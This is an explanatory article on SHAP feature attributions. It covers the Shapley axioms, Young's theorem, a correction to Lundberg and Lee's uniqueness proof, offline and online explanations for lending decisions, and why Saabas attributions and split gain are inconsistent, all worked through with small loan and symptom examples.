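# SHAP explanations: their basis in game theory, the consistency property, and agreement between offline and online use

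## Dividing one prediction among its features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input a positive or negative number. These numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a chosen baseline. The rule for computing them comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint undertaking among the participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the method its name and present form.

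Financial firms use SHAP widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 64% of the firms that used AI reported using Shapley additive explanations. Three-quarters of the 118 respondents used AI, so the figure is based on fewer than ninety firms.

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans. The model is a function that takes a row of facts about an applicant, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. The lender fitted the model to records of past loans, a stage called training, and the model stays fixed for new applicants. For simplicity, this model has two features and counts risk points. High debt adds one point, a recent missed payment adds one point, and having both adds a further point. The lender refuses anyone with more than two points, so it refuses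 an applicant with high debt and a recent missed payment, who scores three.

Anyone can read this model directly. The models lenders use may combine hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can learn what a feature does in them by inspecting the parameters. SHAP therefore works on the trained model, by comparing its outputs for different inputs. Even the toy model poses the problem SHAP has to solve, which is how many of the three points to attribute to the debt. One clearly belongs to it, but the extra point arises only when both features are present, and there is no more reason to attribute it to one than to the other.

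### From a prediction to a game

In cooperative game theory, any subset of the players can form a coalition, and a function $v(S)$ gives the worth of each coalition $S$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If the company knows its profit for every possible set of employees, it can ask what each one deserves to be paid.

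To apply this to a model, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the prediction as the sum to divide. A coalition is then a set of features whose values are known, while the rest are unknown. Chen and colleagues point out that models are "not coalitional games by default". The lender's model, for example, needs a complete row, so it has no output for an applicant whose debt is known but whose payment record is not. Someone therefore has to choose a value function, which sets each coalition's worth by defining the model's output for it. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the known features, written $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, where $f$ is the model and $z_S$ holds the known values. This equals the prediction itself when every feature is known and the average prediction when none are.

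Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with using Shapley values to explain models as early as 2010. Lundberg and Lee later showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that within this form only the Shapley value has a certain set of desirable properties.

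There are several other rules for absent features, and the choice among them substantially affects the result, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. The first calculation uses the simplest rule, which gives each absent feature the value it has in one fixed reference file, here an applicant with low debt and no missed payments. Debt is feature 1 and the missed payment is feature 2. With both absent, the model returns zero, so $v(\varnothing)=0$. With only one present, it returns one point, so $v(1)=v(2)=1$. With both present, it returns the actual score, $v(1,2)=3$.

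### The formula in two forms

If the features are added one at a time, each can be credited with the change it makes to the score, called its marginal contribution. If debt is added first, it raises the score from zero to one, and the missed payment then raises it from one to three. In the other order, debt is credited with two and the missed payment with one.

| Order of entry | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
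|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 1 | 2 |
| Missed payment first | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Whichever feature comes second collects the extra point. Since nothing in the model makes one order more natural than the other, the Shapley value averages over both, and each feature receives 1.5. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value in the same way, as a player's expected marginal worth when all orderings are equally likely. For $M$ players, with $P_i^{\pi}$ standing for the players who come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the definition reads

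$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. A player's marginal contribution depends on who is already present and not on the sequence in which they came, so one can group the orders by the set of predecessors $S$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after. This gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

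$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. In the loan example both weights equal one half, and the debt's share is ½(1 − 0) + ½(3 − 1) = 1.5, as before.

With two players the weights are too simple to show much, so consider a three-player version of one of Shapley's own examples. One person owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a complete pair sells for one dollar. For the right-hand owner, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving after one particular left-hand owner, 1/6 for arriving after the other, and 1/3 for arriving last. The right-hand owner adds nothing by arriving first and completes a pair in every other case, so the value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3, or two-thirds of a dollar. The left-hand owners get one-sixth each. Every coalition size has the same total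 weight, here one-third, split equally among the coalitions of that size. There are fewer very small and very large coalitions than mid-sized ones, so each of them counts for more.

Grouping the orders greatly reduces the computation. Ten features can enter in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,024 coalitions. But thirty features form more than a billion coalitions, which is still too many, so software for realistic models estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

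### Base value and background data

The base value is the value function's output when every feature is absent. The SHAP values measure departures from it, and adding them all to the base value gives the prediction. In the calculation above, the base value was zero because the reference file scored zero.

Comparing an applicant with a single reference file is rather arbitrary. More often an analyst takes a collection of rows, called the background data, fills in the absent features from each row in turn and averages the model's outputs. Suppose the lender uses four past applicants, two of whom had high debt and none of whom had missed a payment. Their scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the base value is 0.5. Setting debt to high in all four rows gives an average of 1. Setting the missed payment in all four gives 3, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 2. With both set, every row scores 3. Debt therefore adds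 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for a SHAP value of 0.75. The missed payment adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for a SHAP value of 1.75.

In this explanation, the average score over the background data is 0.5. The missed payment raises it by 1.75 and the high debt by 0.75, which brings it to 3. These numbers are in the units of the model's output, here risk points. For a model that outputs log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), they would be in log-odds, not percentages.

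A negative SHAP value means that the feature moved the prediction down. Suppose a second applicant has low debt and a missed payment, and scores one point. Against the same background data, the low debt gets −0.75 and the missed payment gets 1.25. Both applicants missed a payment, but the SHAP value for it differs by half a point between them because it also depends on each applicant's other features.

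A SHAP value also does not give the effect of changing the feature. If the first applicant had paid on time, the score would have been one instead of three, a difference of two points, but the SHAP value is 1.75.

A SHAP value is a comparison with the background data. This is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets zero for income, however large its coefficient. Chen and colleagues point out that using the coefficient times the value as the feature's contribution would implicitly compare the feature with zero instead.

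The same choice of comparison has long arisen in credit regulation. American lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing a loan. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notification rule, describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose these reasons. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The comparison group plays the same role as background data in SHAP, although neither method is a SHAP calculation, and it can determine which reason comes first. For example, debt and the missed payment tied at 1.5 against the clean reference file, but the missed payment has more than twice the share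 of debt against the four past applicants.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

The explanation so far is local because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases, usually by ranking the features. The Bank of England's survey counted such rankings separately, as "feature importance", and 72% of the AI-using firms used them.

To rank features globally, one can explain many predictions and summarise the SHAP values for each feature. According to AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*, SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers three summaries: the mean of the absolute values, the median, and the mean of the squares. (The "baseline" in that title is a stored summary for detecting later drift, not the base value.) These summaries can produce different rankings. Suppose that over four applicants the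 SHAP values for missed payments are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and those for debt are 1.6, −1.6, 1.6 and −1.6. Debt ranks first by mean absolute value, 1.6 to 1.5, but missed payments rank first by mean square, 3 to 2.56, because squaring favours a feature that matters a lot in a few cases.

A ranking of features over the whole dataset does not explain a particular refusal, whichever summary the lender picks. For the first of those four applicants, missed payments contribute 3 points and debt contributes 1.6, so the applicant would learn the wrong main reason from a ranking that puts debt first.

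### Offline and online explanations

The same lender may explain the same decision at more than one time and place. An offline explanation is computed outside the live decision path, for instance during model development, in an overnight batch job or in an audit. An online explanation is one that the live system computes, or retrieves from storage, when it makes the prediction.

The meanings of "offline" and "online" vary between fields. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022), which deals with predictions about business processes, uses "offline" for cases that have already finished and "online" for cases still running. The distinction above is instead about the computation.

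AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022) announced explanations on live endpoints, in addition to the existing bulk reports from batch processing. An endpoint is the address where an application sends requests for predictions. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, the application sends one request, the explainer calls the model for the predictions it needs, and the endpoint returns the prediction and the feature attributions together.

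According to *ONNXExplainer* (2023), which presents software for explaining neural networks, analysts typically examine decisions offline, as needed, whereas industries such as consumer finance need immediate responses. In lending, this urgency comes more from how lenders work than from the American notification rule. The CFPB gives a creditor 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant, which is ample time to compute explanations overnight. But a website may show the reason for a refusal on the spot, or a loan officer may want to see the SHAP values before deciding whether to overrule the model. An online explanation can also use the feature values the model has just received, so nobody has to reconstruct them later.

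Computing explanations offline suits a global ranking of features, which needs them for many applicants at once. It also suits an auditor or a complaints team, who may review a refusal months later. With no customer waiting, they can use more background data and a slower, more exact calculation.

The refused applicant may well end up with two different explanations on file. If the website compared the application with the clean reference file, it attributed 1.5 points each to the debt and the missed payment. If an auditor later compares the application with the four past applicants, the auditor will attribute 1.75 points to the missed payment and 0.75 to the debt. Both calculations are correct, and both explain the same model's score of three for the same applicant.

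## The axioms behind the Shapley value

The applicant's three points could also be divided without averaging over the orders of entry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) considers a simpler rule, which gives each player the average worth of all the coalitions that include that player. Against the clean reference file, debt is worth one point alone and three points together with the missed payment, so it would receive 2. The missed payment would also receive 2, bringing the total to four points instead of three. The rule also credits features that the model ignores. If the application form had a third field of this kind, the coalitions that include it would be worth 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the field would receive 1.25 points.

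Game theorists exclude such rules with axioms, requirements that a rule must meet in every game. Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies a short list of axioms.

### Shapley's axioms

Most modern accounts list four axioms. In the table, $\phi_i(v)$ is the share that a rule gives to player $i$ in the game $v$.

| Axiom | Requirement | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the worth of the full coalition | $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$ |
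| Symmetry | Two players who add the same to every coalition receive the same | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ |
| Null player | A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$ |
| Additivity | A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each | $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ |

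In the sum of two games, each coalition is worth what it earns in one plus what it earns in the other. If the same employees run a shop and a market stall, additivity lets the owner work out their pay for each business separately and add the two amounts.

Game theory assumes that the empty coalition is worth zero, but for a model it is worth the base value. Subtracting the base value from the worth of every coalition meets the assumption and leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

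According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley himself stated only three axioms. His efficiency axiom also covers null players. It says that if only the members of a group $T$ affect a coalition's worth, so that $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, then those members share exactly $v(T)$. If player $i$ is null, this applies both to the full set of players and to the full set without $i$. The two sets have the same worth, so $i$ receives nothing. Shapley's symmetry axiom says that relabelling the players does not change what they receive. Gevaert and Saeys call this anonymity and show that it implies the version in the table, which is all the proof needs. They also warn that many papers use "dummy" for both the null-player axiom and a stronger one, by which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount.

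### Why only one rule meets all four

The proof starts with unanimity games. For any group of players $R$, the unanimity game $u_R$ is worth 1 if everyone in $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying it by a number $c$ gives a game worth $c$ when everyone in $R$ is present. Players outside $R$ add nothing, so by the null-player axiom they receive nothing. Players inside $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to $c$, so each member of $R$ must receive $c$ divided by the size of $R$.

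Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each with its own multiplier $c_R$. To find the multipliers, begin with single players and work upwards. The multiplier of a group is its worth minus the multipliers of all the smaller groups inside it, so it measures what the group achieves together beyond what its parts achieve. In the loan example, debt has a multiplier of 1, the missed payment has a multiplier of 1, and the pair has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Additivity then settles every player's share:

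$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{c_R}{|R|}.$$

Debt receives its own point and half of the pair's point, for a total of 1.5, as before. The formula also reproduces the shares in the glove game. Each matching pair has a multiplier of 1, and all three owners together have a multiplier of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because a second left-hand glove does not make a second pair. The right-hand owner gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and each left-hand owner gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

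This shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders does satisfy them. Within any single order, each player's contribution starts from the total that the previous player reached, so the contributions add up to $v(N)$. A null player contributes zero in every order. The average treats two interchangeable players alike because, for every order, it also includes the order with those two players swapped. It is additive because each marginal contribution is additive.

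A lender with one model does not need to apply the axioms to all possible games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply them to the games built from the given game by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players can contribute. In the loan example, the subgame with debt alone is the unanimity game for debt, and the subgame with the missed payment alone is the unanimity game for the missed payment. Subtracting both from the original game leaves the unanimity game for the pair.

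### Young's theorem

The economist Peyton Young found a way to do without additivity. The theorem appeared in a journal in 1985, but Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, had already given a full proof. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity, which compares two games with the same players. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in $v$ as in $w$, the player's share in $v$ must be at least as large too:

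$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\; w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w).$$

The Shapley value has this property because it averages marginal contributions with positive weights. By Young's theorem, no other efficient and symmetric rule has it.

The theorem works because a player's share can depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. If these are the same in both games, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two shares must be equal. The null-player axiom follows from this. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the all-zero game, namely zero, and so also receives zero.

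The comparison with the four past applicants shows how the rest of the proof works. After subtracting the base value of 0.5, debt is worth 0.5 alone, the missed payment 1.5 alone, and the two together 2.5. As a sum of unanimity games, that is 0.5 for debt, 1.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the pair. Removing the term for the missed payment alone leaves a smaller game with a total of 1. Debt adds the same amounts in this game as in the original, so its share is the same in both. The missed payment now adds nothing alone and 0.5 after debt, as it would if the pair's term were the whole game. In a game with only that term, symmetry and efficiency would give it half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it also gets 0.25 in the smaller game. Debt gets the remaining 0.75 there, and therefore 0.75 in the original game, which leaves 1.75 for the missed payment. These are the SHAP values that averaging over orders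 gave, and the argument did not add up shares from different games.

With more players, the same step reduces any game to a smaller one. If a player is outside one of the groups in the sum, removing that group's term doesn't change the player's share. Players who belong to every group are interchangeable, so they split equally what is left after the others' shares. Young's proof is a little longer because it uses only games in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as they are separately. Models do not satisfy that restriction, since a feature can lower a score, but the theorem holds without it.

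Young points out that Shapley's axioms imply that a player's share depends only on the player's own marginal contributions. If those contributions are the same in two games $v$ and $w$, the player is null in the difference $v - w$ and receives zero there, so by linearity (additivity extended to multiples of games) the player's shares in $v$ and $w$ are equal. Young's theorem shows that this property, together with efficiency and symmetry, implies the null-player and linearity axioms.

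### SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem on Young's axioms, which they renamed. Efficiency became local accuracy, which requires the base value and the SHAP values to add up to the prediction. Strong monotonicity became consistency, which requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its SHAP value is also at least as large in the second. They added missingness, which requires a feature marked absent in the explained input to receive zero.

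Missingness is easy to confuse with the null-player axiom, which covers a player that is present but changes nothing. Missingness applies to a feature that the explained input lacks, such as the payment record of an applicant who has never borrowed, if the lender marks that field as absent. It has no effect when every field has a value, as in all the loan calculations so far. Lundberg and Lee included it because their framework allows an explained input to have absent features, which Young's games do not.

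Their list leaves out symmetry. They wrote that it was redundant in this setting and offered a proof that consistency implies it, but the loan example shows that the proof is wrong.

A rule could credit the features in the same fixed order for every model and every applicant, with the missed payment first and debt second. This rule satisfies local accuracy, because the contributions in any one order add up to the whole. It satisfies missingness if it skips absent features and gives them zero. It also satisfies consistency, because each share is a single marginal contribution, so if all of a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in another model, its share is too. But against the clean reference file, the rule gives the missed payment 1 point and debt 2, although the two features are interchangeable. The Shapley value gives each of them 1.5.

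Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, proves that fixed-order rules have the three properties for any number of features. The thesis illustrates this with a game that has the same four worths as the loan example. It also locates the mistake in Lundberg and Lee's proof. They swap two features in an equation and assume that the result still holds, but that step already requires symmetry. Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, describes the hidden assumption as the idea that a feature's name cannot affect its share.

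The error was known earlier from a counterexample in Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), in which far more credit shifts between features. The model is the product of three features, $x_1x_2x_3$, and all three equal 1 in the input being explained. In the data, each feature is independently 1 with some small probability and otherwise 0, and the value function averages over the absent features. The Shapley value gives each feature about one-third. Adding the features in a fixed order gives almost all the credit to the last one, because the expected product stays close to zero until all three are known. If the probability is 1%, the last feature receives 0.99, the second about 0.01 and the first about 0.0001.

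Nor does a rule have to choose a single order. Fisher proves that any weighted average over the orders satisfies local accuracy and consistency, as long as the weights are not negative and add up to one:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

In the loan example, such rules can give debt any share from 1 to 2. A worse rule that also has all three properties is to compute the ordinary SHAP values and then, whenever both features are present, add ten points to debt and subtract ten from the missed payment. The total is still right, and because the adjustment is the same for every model, it never reverses a comparison between two models. But a model that ignored both features would get values of +10 and −10, so without symmetry the three properties do not guarantee that a null player receives zero.

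### The repaired theorem

Simply adding symmetry to the list can create a conflict with missingness. Van Batenburg gives an example with two interchangeable features, only the first of which is present in the input being explained. Each is worth 1 alone, and the base value is zero. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for the absent feature, and symmetry then requires the same for the present one. But the prediction is 1, so these attributions violate local accuracy, and no explanation can satisfy all three requirements.

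The fix is to apply symmetry only to the active features, those present in the explained input. The thesis restricts consistency in the same way, comparing marginal contributions only within coalitions of active features. Absent features are not supposed to affect the explanation, so the model's behaviour when they are present should not affect the comparison. This makes consistency a stronger requirement, because it now applies even when two models would treat the absent features differently.

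Van Batenburg also corrects the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. With $A$ for the set of active features, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the corrected version is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq A\\ i\in S}}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|A|-|S|)!}{|A|!}\left[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\right]$$

for active features, and zero for the others. This is the subset formula from the previous section, except that $S$ now includes the feature in question and absent features no longer count as players. The published theorem has the weights for coalitions that leave the feature out, but applies them to coalitions that include it. It also counts all the features in the weights, whether active or not.

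An example with three features, of which the first two are active, shows the effect. The empty coalition is worth 0, the two active features together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 1. The published formula gives each active feature 1/6 + 1/3 = ½, so the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. The corrected formula gives each of them ½ + ½ = 1. If all the features are active, the published formula is undefined, because the term for the largest coalition contains the factorial of −1. The error looks like a slip in notation, because Lundberg and Lee print the right weights elsewhere in the same paper, where they describe an older method.

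With these changes, the theorem correctly states that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. To prove this, van Batenburg turns the model into a game among only the active features, since missingness already gives the others zero. The other three properties then correspond to Young's three axioms, so Young's theorem applies. Van Batenburg assumes that each coalition corresponds to a distinct model input, which ensures that every possible game comes from some model.

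The Shapley value is unique only once someone has chosen a value function, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice. The applicant's two conflicting explanations are both Shapley values, and both satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi list a series of published methods that apply the Shapley value to the same task with different value functions and get very different results. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any one of them. That is a fair criticism of the claim that SHAP is the only acceptable explanation. For a lender who has settled on a value function, though, the theorem still usefully rules out every other way of dividing the score, provided that the axioms are reasonable requirements for an explanation.

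### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Shapley's axioms were meant for sharing out gains among people. An explanation pays nobody, so each axiom needs a separate justification here.

Efficiency is the easiest axiom to defend. Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the problem itself, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. An applicant whose explanation adds up to that difference knows that the lender has not left out a large factor. Someone who only wants to know which features matter most doesn't need efficiency, and might prefer the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. In the glove game, the Banzhaf value gives three-quarters of a dollar to the right-hand owner and one-quarter to each left-hand owner, or $1.25 in all. Unlike the Shapley value, it always gives two players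 who merge into one the sum of their former shares. If the left-hand owners merge, their combined Banzhaf value stays at one-half, but their combined Shapley value rises from one-third to one-half. SHAP values can therefore depend on whether an analyst treats two related columns as one feature or two.

Efficiency also means that the individual shares include interaction effects without showing them separately. In the example, one of the three points arises only when debt and a missed payment occur together, but a model that added 1.5 points for each would have the same SHAP values of 1.5 and 1.5.

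Hardly anyone objects to the null-player axiom. Without it, an equal split of the total among all features would satisfy the other three axioms but explain nothing. Whether a feature that the model never uses counts as a null player depends on the value function. The axiom gives every null player a value of zero, but a SHAP value of zero does not show that a feature had no effect. If a feature raises the score by one point when it enters first and lowers it by one point when it enters second, its SHAP value is zero because the two effects cancel.

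Symmetry is more controversial, though Sundararajan and Najmi consider it obviously justified. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) object to it when two features carry the same information and one causes the other. Symmetry forces an equal split, but an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause. Frye et al. drop symmetry and keep the other three axioms, which leaves exactly the weighted averages over feature orders. An analyst who knows which feature is the cause can then put weight only on the orders in which it comes first.

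They tried this on census data with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status, and measured how much of the model's accuracy each feature accounted for. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but with the restricted orders it had the largest share of any feature, about three percentage points of accuracy. That is substantial, because the model was 85% accurate and always predicting the larger income class would have been 76% accurate. The two values measure different things, since with the restricted orders sex also gets credit for what it reveals about marital status, occupation and working hours. That credit may well be worth including when investigating discrimination.

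Fisher makes a similar point about the order in which people obtain information. In an invented example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health worker has COVID-19. Learning of a fever raises the estimate from 10% to 20% if nothing else is known, but only from 96% to 99% after a positive swab test. SHAP averages over all orders and assigns the fever about 7 percentage points. Clinics usually check for fever before taking a swab, and in those orders the fever contributes 10 points. Fisher adds that symmetry makes more sense for employees, because a company can subtract hiring costs from profit before dividing it, while the price of a medical test can't be subtracted from a probability.

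These are good reasons to drop symmetry when there is a known causal or practical order. They are weaker for a loan refusal, where the lender would choose the weights. A lender that preferred to blame debt could raise debt's share from 1.5 to 2 by putting it last, which symmetry prevents. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, regard the asymmetric approach's sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

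Additivity is most clearly useful for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees. If debt has a SHAP value of 2 in one tree and 1 in another, it's natural to expect 1.5 for their average. Additivity, with the corresponding rule for multiples, guarantees this as long as both calculations use the same value function and features. Sundararajan and Najmi argue more generally that an attribution forces a model into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. The guarantee covers only outputs that add up. Many credit models sum the log-odds from their trees and then convert the total into a probability, so SHAP values for the individual trees add up in log-odds but not in probabilities.

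For models with interactions, it is less clear what additivity means. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful, and quote a textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The decomposition into unanimity games supports their objection. Against the clean reference file, the multipliers of 1, 1 and 1 match the three scoring rules in the lender's model. Against the four past applicants, they are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the proof adds up shares from games that correspond to nothing in the model.

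Kumar and colleagues also consider dropping additivity. A rule could then give null features zero and divide the total equally among the other features. If a model added 9 points for debt and 1 for a missed payment, this rule would give each feature 5, which is a bad explanation. They conclude that additivity seems necessary for explaining additive models. But the stronger dummy axiom would be enough here, because each feature adds the same amount to every coalition and the axiom gives it that amount, 9 for debt and 1 for the missed payment.

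The problem returns when the features interact. Suppose the model adds one more point when both features are present, for a total of 11. Neither feature now contributes a constant amount, so a rule that splits everything except constant contributions equally would give each of them 5.5. The Shapley values are 9.5 and 1.5. Additivity rules out the equal split, and so does strong monotonicity, because debt's share would fall from 9 to 5.5 even though it now adds 9 or 10 points, depending on the order, instead of always adding 9. Someone who finds additivity hard to justify can therefore reach the same SHAP values through consistency.

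## What the consistency property promises

Consistency also matters outside the uniqueness theorem, because lenders revise their models. Suppose a new version of the scoring model adds more points for a missed payment than the old one. If the explanation of a refusal attributed less to the missed payment than before, anyone comparing the two explanations would misunderstand the change. Consistency rules this out for the Shapley value, but only under a condition that short descriptions tend to omit.

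### The condition and the proof

The property concerns one feature $i$ in two models, $f$ and $f'$, at the same input $x$. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the models' value functions at $x$, both built with the same rule for absent features. Lundberg and Lee's consistency property is Young's strong monotonicity applied to $v$ and $v'$. If $v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\ge v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$.

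The condition contains one inequality for every coalition that lacks the feature. With two features there are two inequalities, and with thirty there are more than 500 million. If any inequality fails, the property guarantees nothing about the feature's share. Shares are signed numbers, so a change from −3 to −1 counts as an increase, although the feature now moves the prediction less.

The Shapley value has the property because its weights are all positive, as the difference between the two shares shows:

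$$\phi_i(f',x)-\phi_i(f,x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big(\big[v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\Big).$$

The condition makes every term in the large brackets zero or more, so the sum cannot be negative. If even one marginal contribution is strictly larger in the second model, so is the share. The weights add up to one, so the change in the share lies between the smallest and largest changes in the marginal contributions.

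The proof uses nothing about the models except their marginal contributions, so it works for any value function.

### Fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small decision trees to show how other methods fail this test. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and each result leads to another check or to an output. Each check is called a split because it divides the cases into two groups. The paper's two trees score a patient's risk of a disease from two symptoms.

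| Symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

Model B is model A with 10 points added for every patient who coughs. The four cases are equally likely, so the average output is 20 for model A and 25 for model B.

For a patient with both symptoms, the cough raises model A's expected output from 20 to 40 if it is added first, and from 40 to 80 if it is added after the fever. Its SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 20 and 40, which is 30. In model B, the cough raises the expected output from 25 to 50 if it is added first and from 45 to 90 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average of 25 and 45, or 35. Both marginal contributions are larger in model B, so the SHAP value rises, as consistency requires. It rises by 5 instead of 10 because half of all patients cough, which also raises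 the base value by 5. The fever adds 20 or 40 in both models, depending on the order, and keeps its SHAP value of 30.

Apart from methods that work for any model, Lundberg and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for dividing a single tree prediction among the features, which came from Ando Saabas. It follows the patient's path down the tree and, at each split, credits the feature used there with the change in the average output of the remaining cases. The tree for model A splits on fever first. The average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The tree for model B splits on cough first. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's credit drops from 40 to 25 although model B relies on it more, and fever's credit doubles although its role is the same in both models.

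The extra 10 points moved cough to the top of the tree. Tree-building software usually starts with the split that reduces the error most, and in model B that is the split on cough. But when an output depends on two symptoms occurring together, the second one on the path gets most of the credit, so cough lost more credit by moving to the top than it gained from the 10 points.

Saabas's method is inconsistent because its order depends on the tree, so a change to the model can also change the order. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the use of a single order, which isn't quite right. A rule that uses the same fixed order for every model is consistent too. If both trees split on fever first, cough's credit would rise from 40 to 45.

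The effect of position grows with the depth of the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that when a model requires several conditions at once, Saabas's method gives splits near the top much less credit than splits near the bottom. Suppose there were a third symptom, equally common and independent of the others, and the output were 80 only for patients with all three. The average would rise along the path from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, so Saabas's method would credit the three symptoms with 10, 20 and 40, whereas SHAP would give each of them 23⅓. The paper also shows that with infinitely many random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, Saabas's credits converge to the SHAP values because the trees cover all the orders, though real ensembles are finite and their splits are not random.

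### Split gain and other global measures

Split gain has a similar problem, and far more people have relied on it. This global measure credits each feature with the total reduction in error from its splits. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* that three popular packages, XGBoost, scikit-learn and gbm, used it as their default measure of feature importance.

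The comparison of the two trees assumes equal numbers of training cases with each combination of symptoms, and outputs that match the data exactly. In model A, the mean squared error is 1,200 before any split. Splitting on fever reduces it by 400, and splitting on cough reduces it by the remaining 800. In model B, the error starts at 1,425. Splitting on cough reduces it by 625, and splitting on fever by the remaining 800. The gain for cough therefore falls from 800 to 625 between model A and model B, while the gain for fever doubles.

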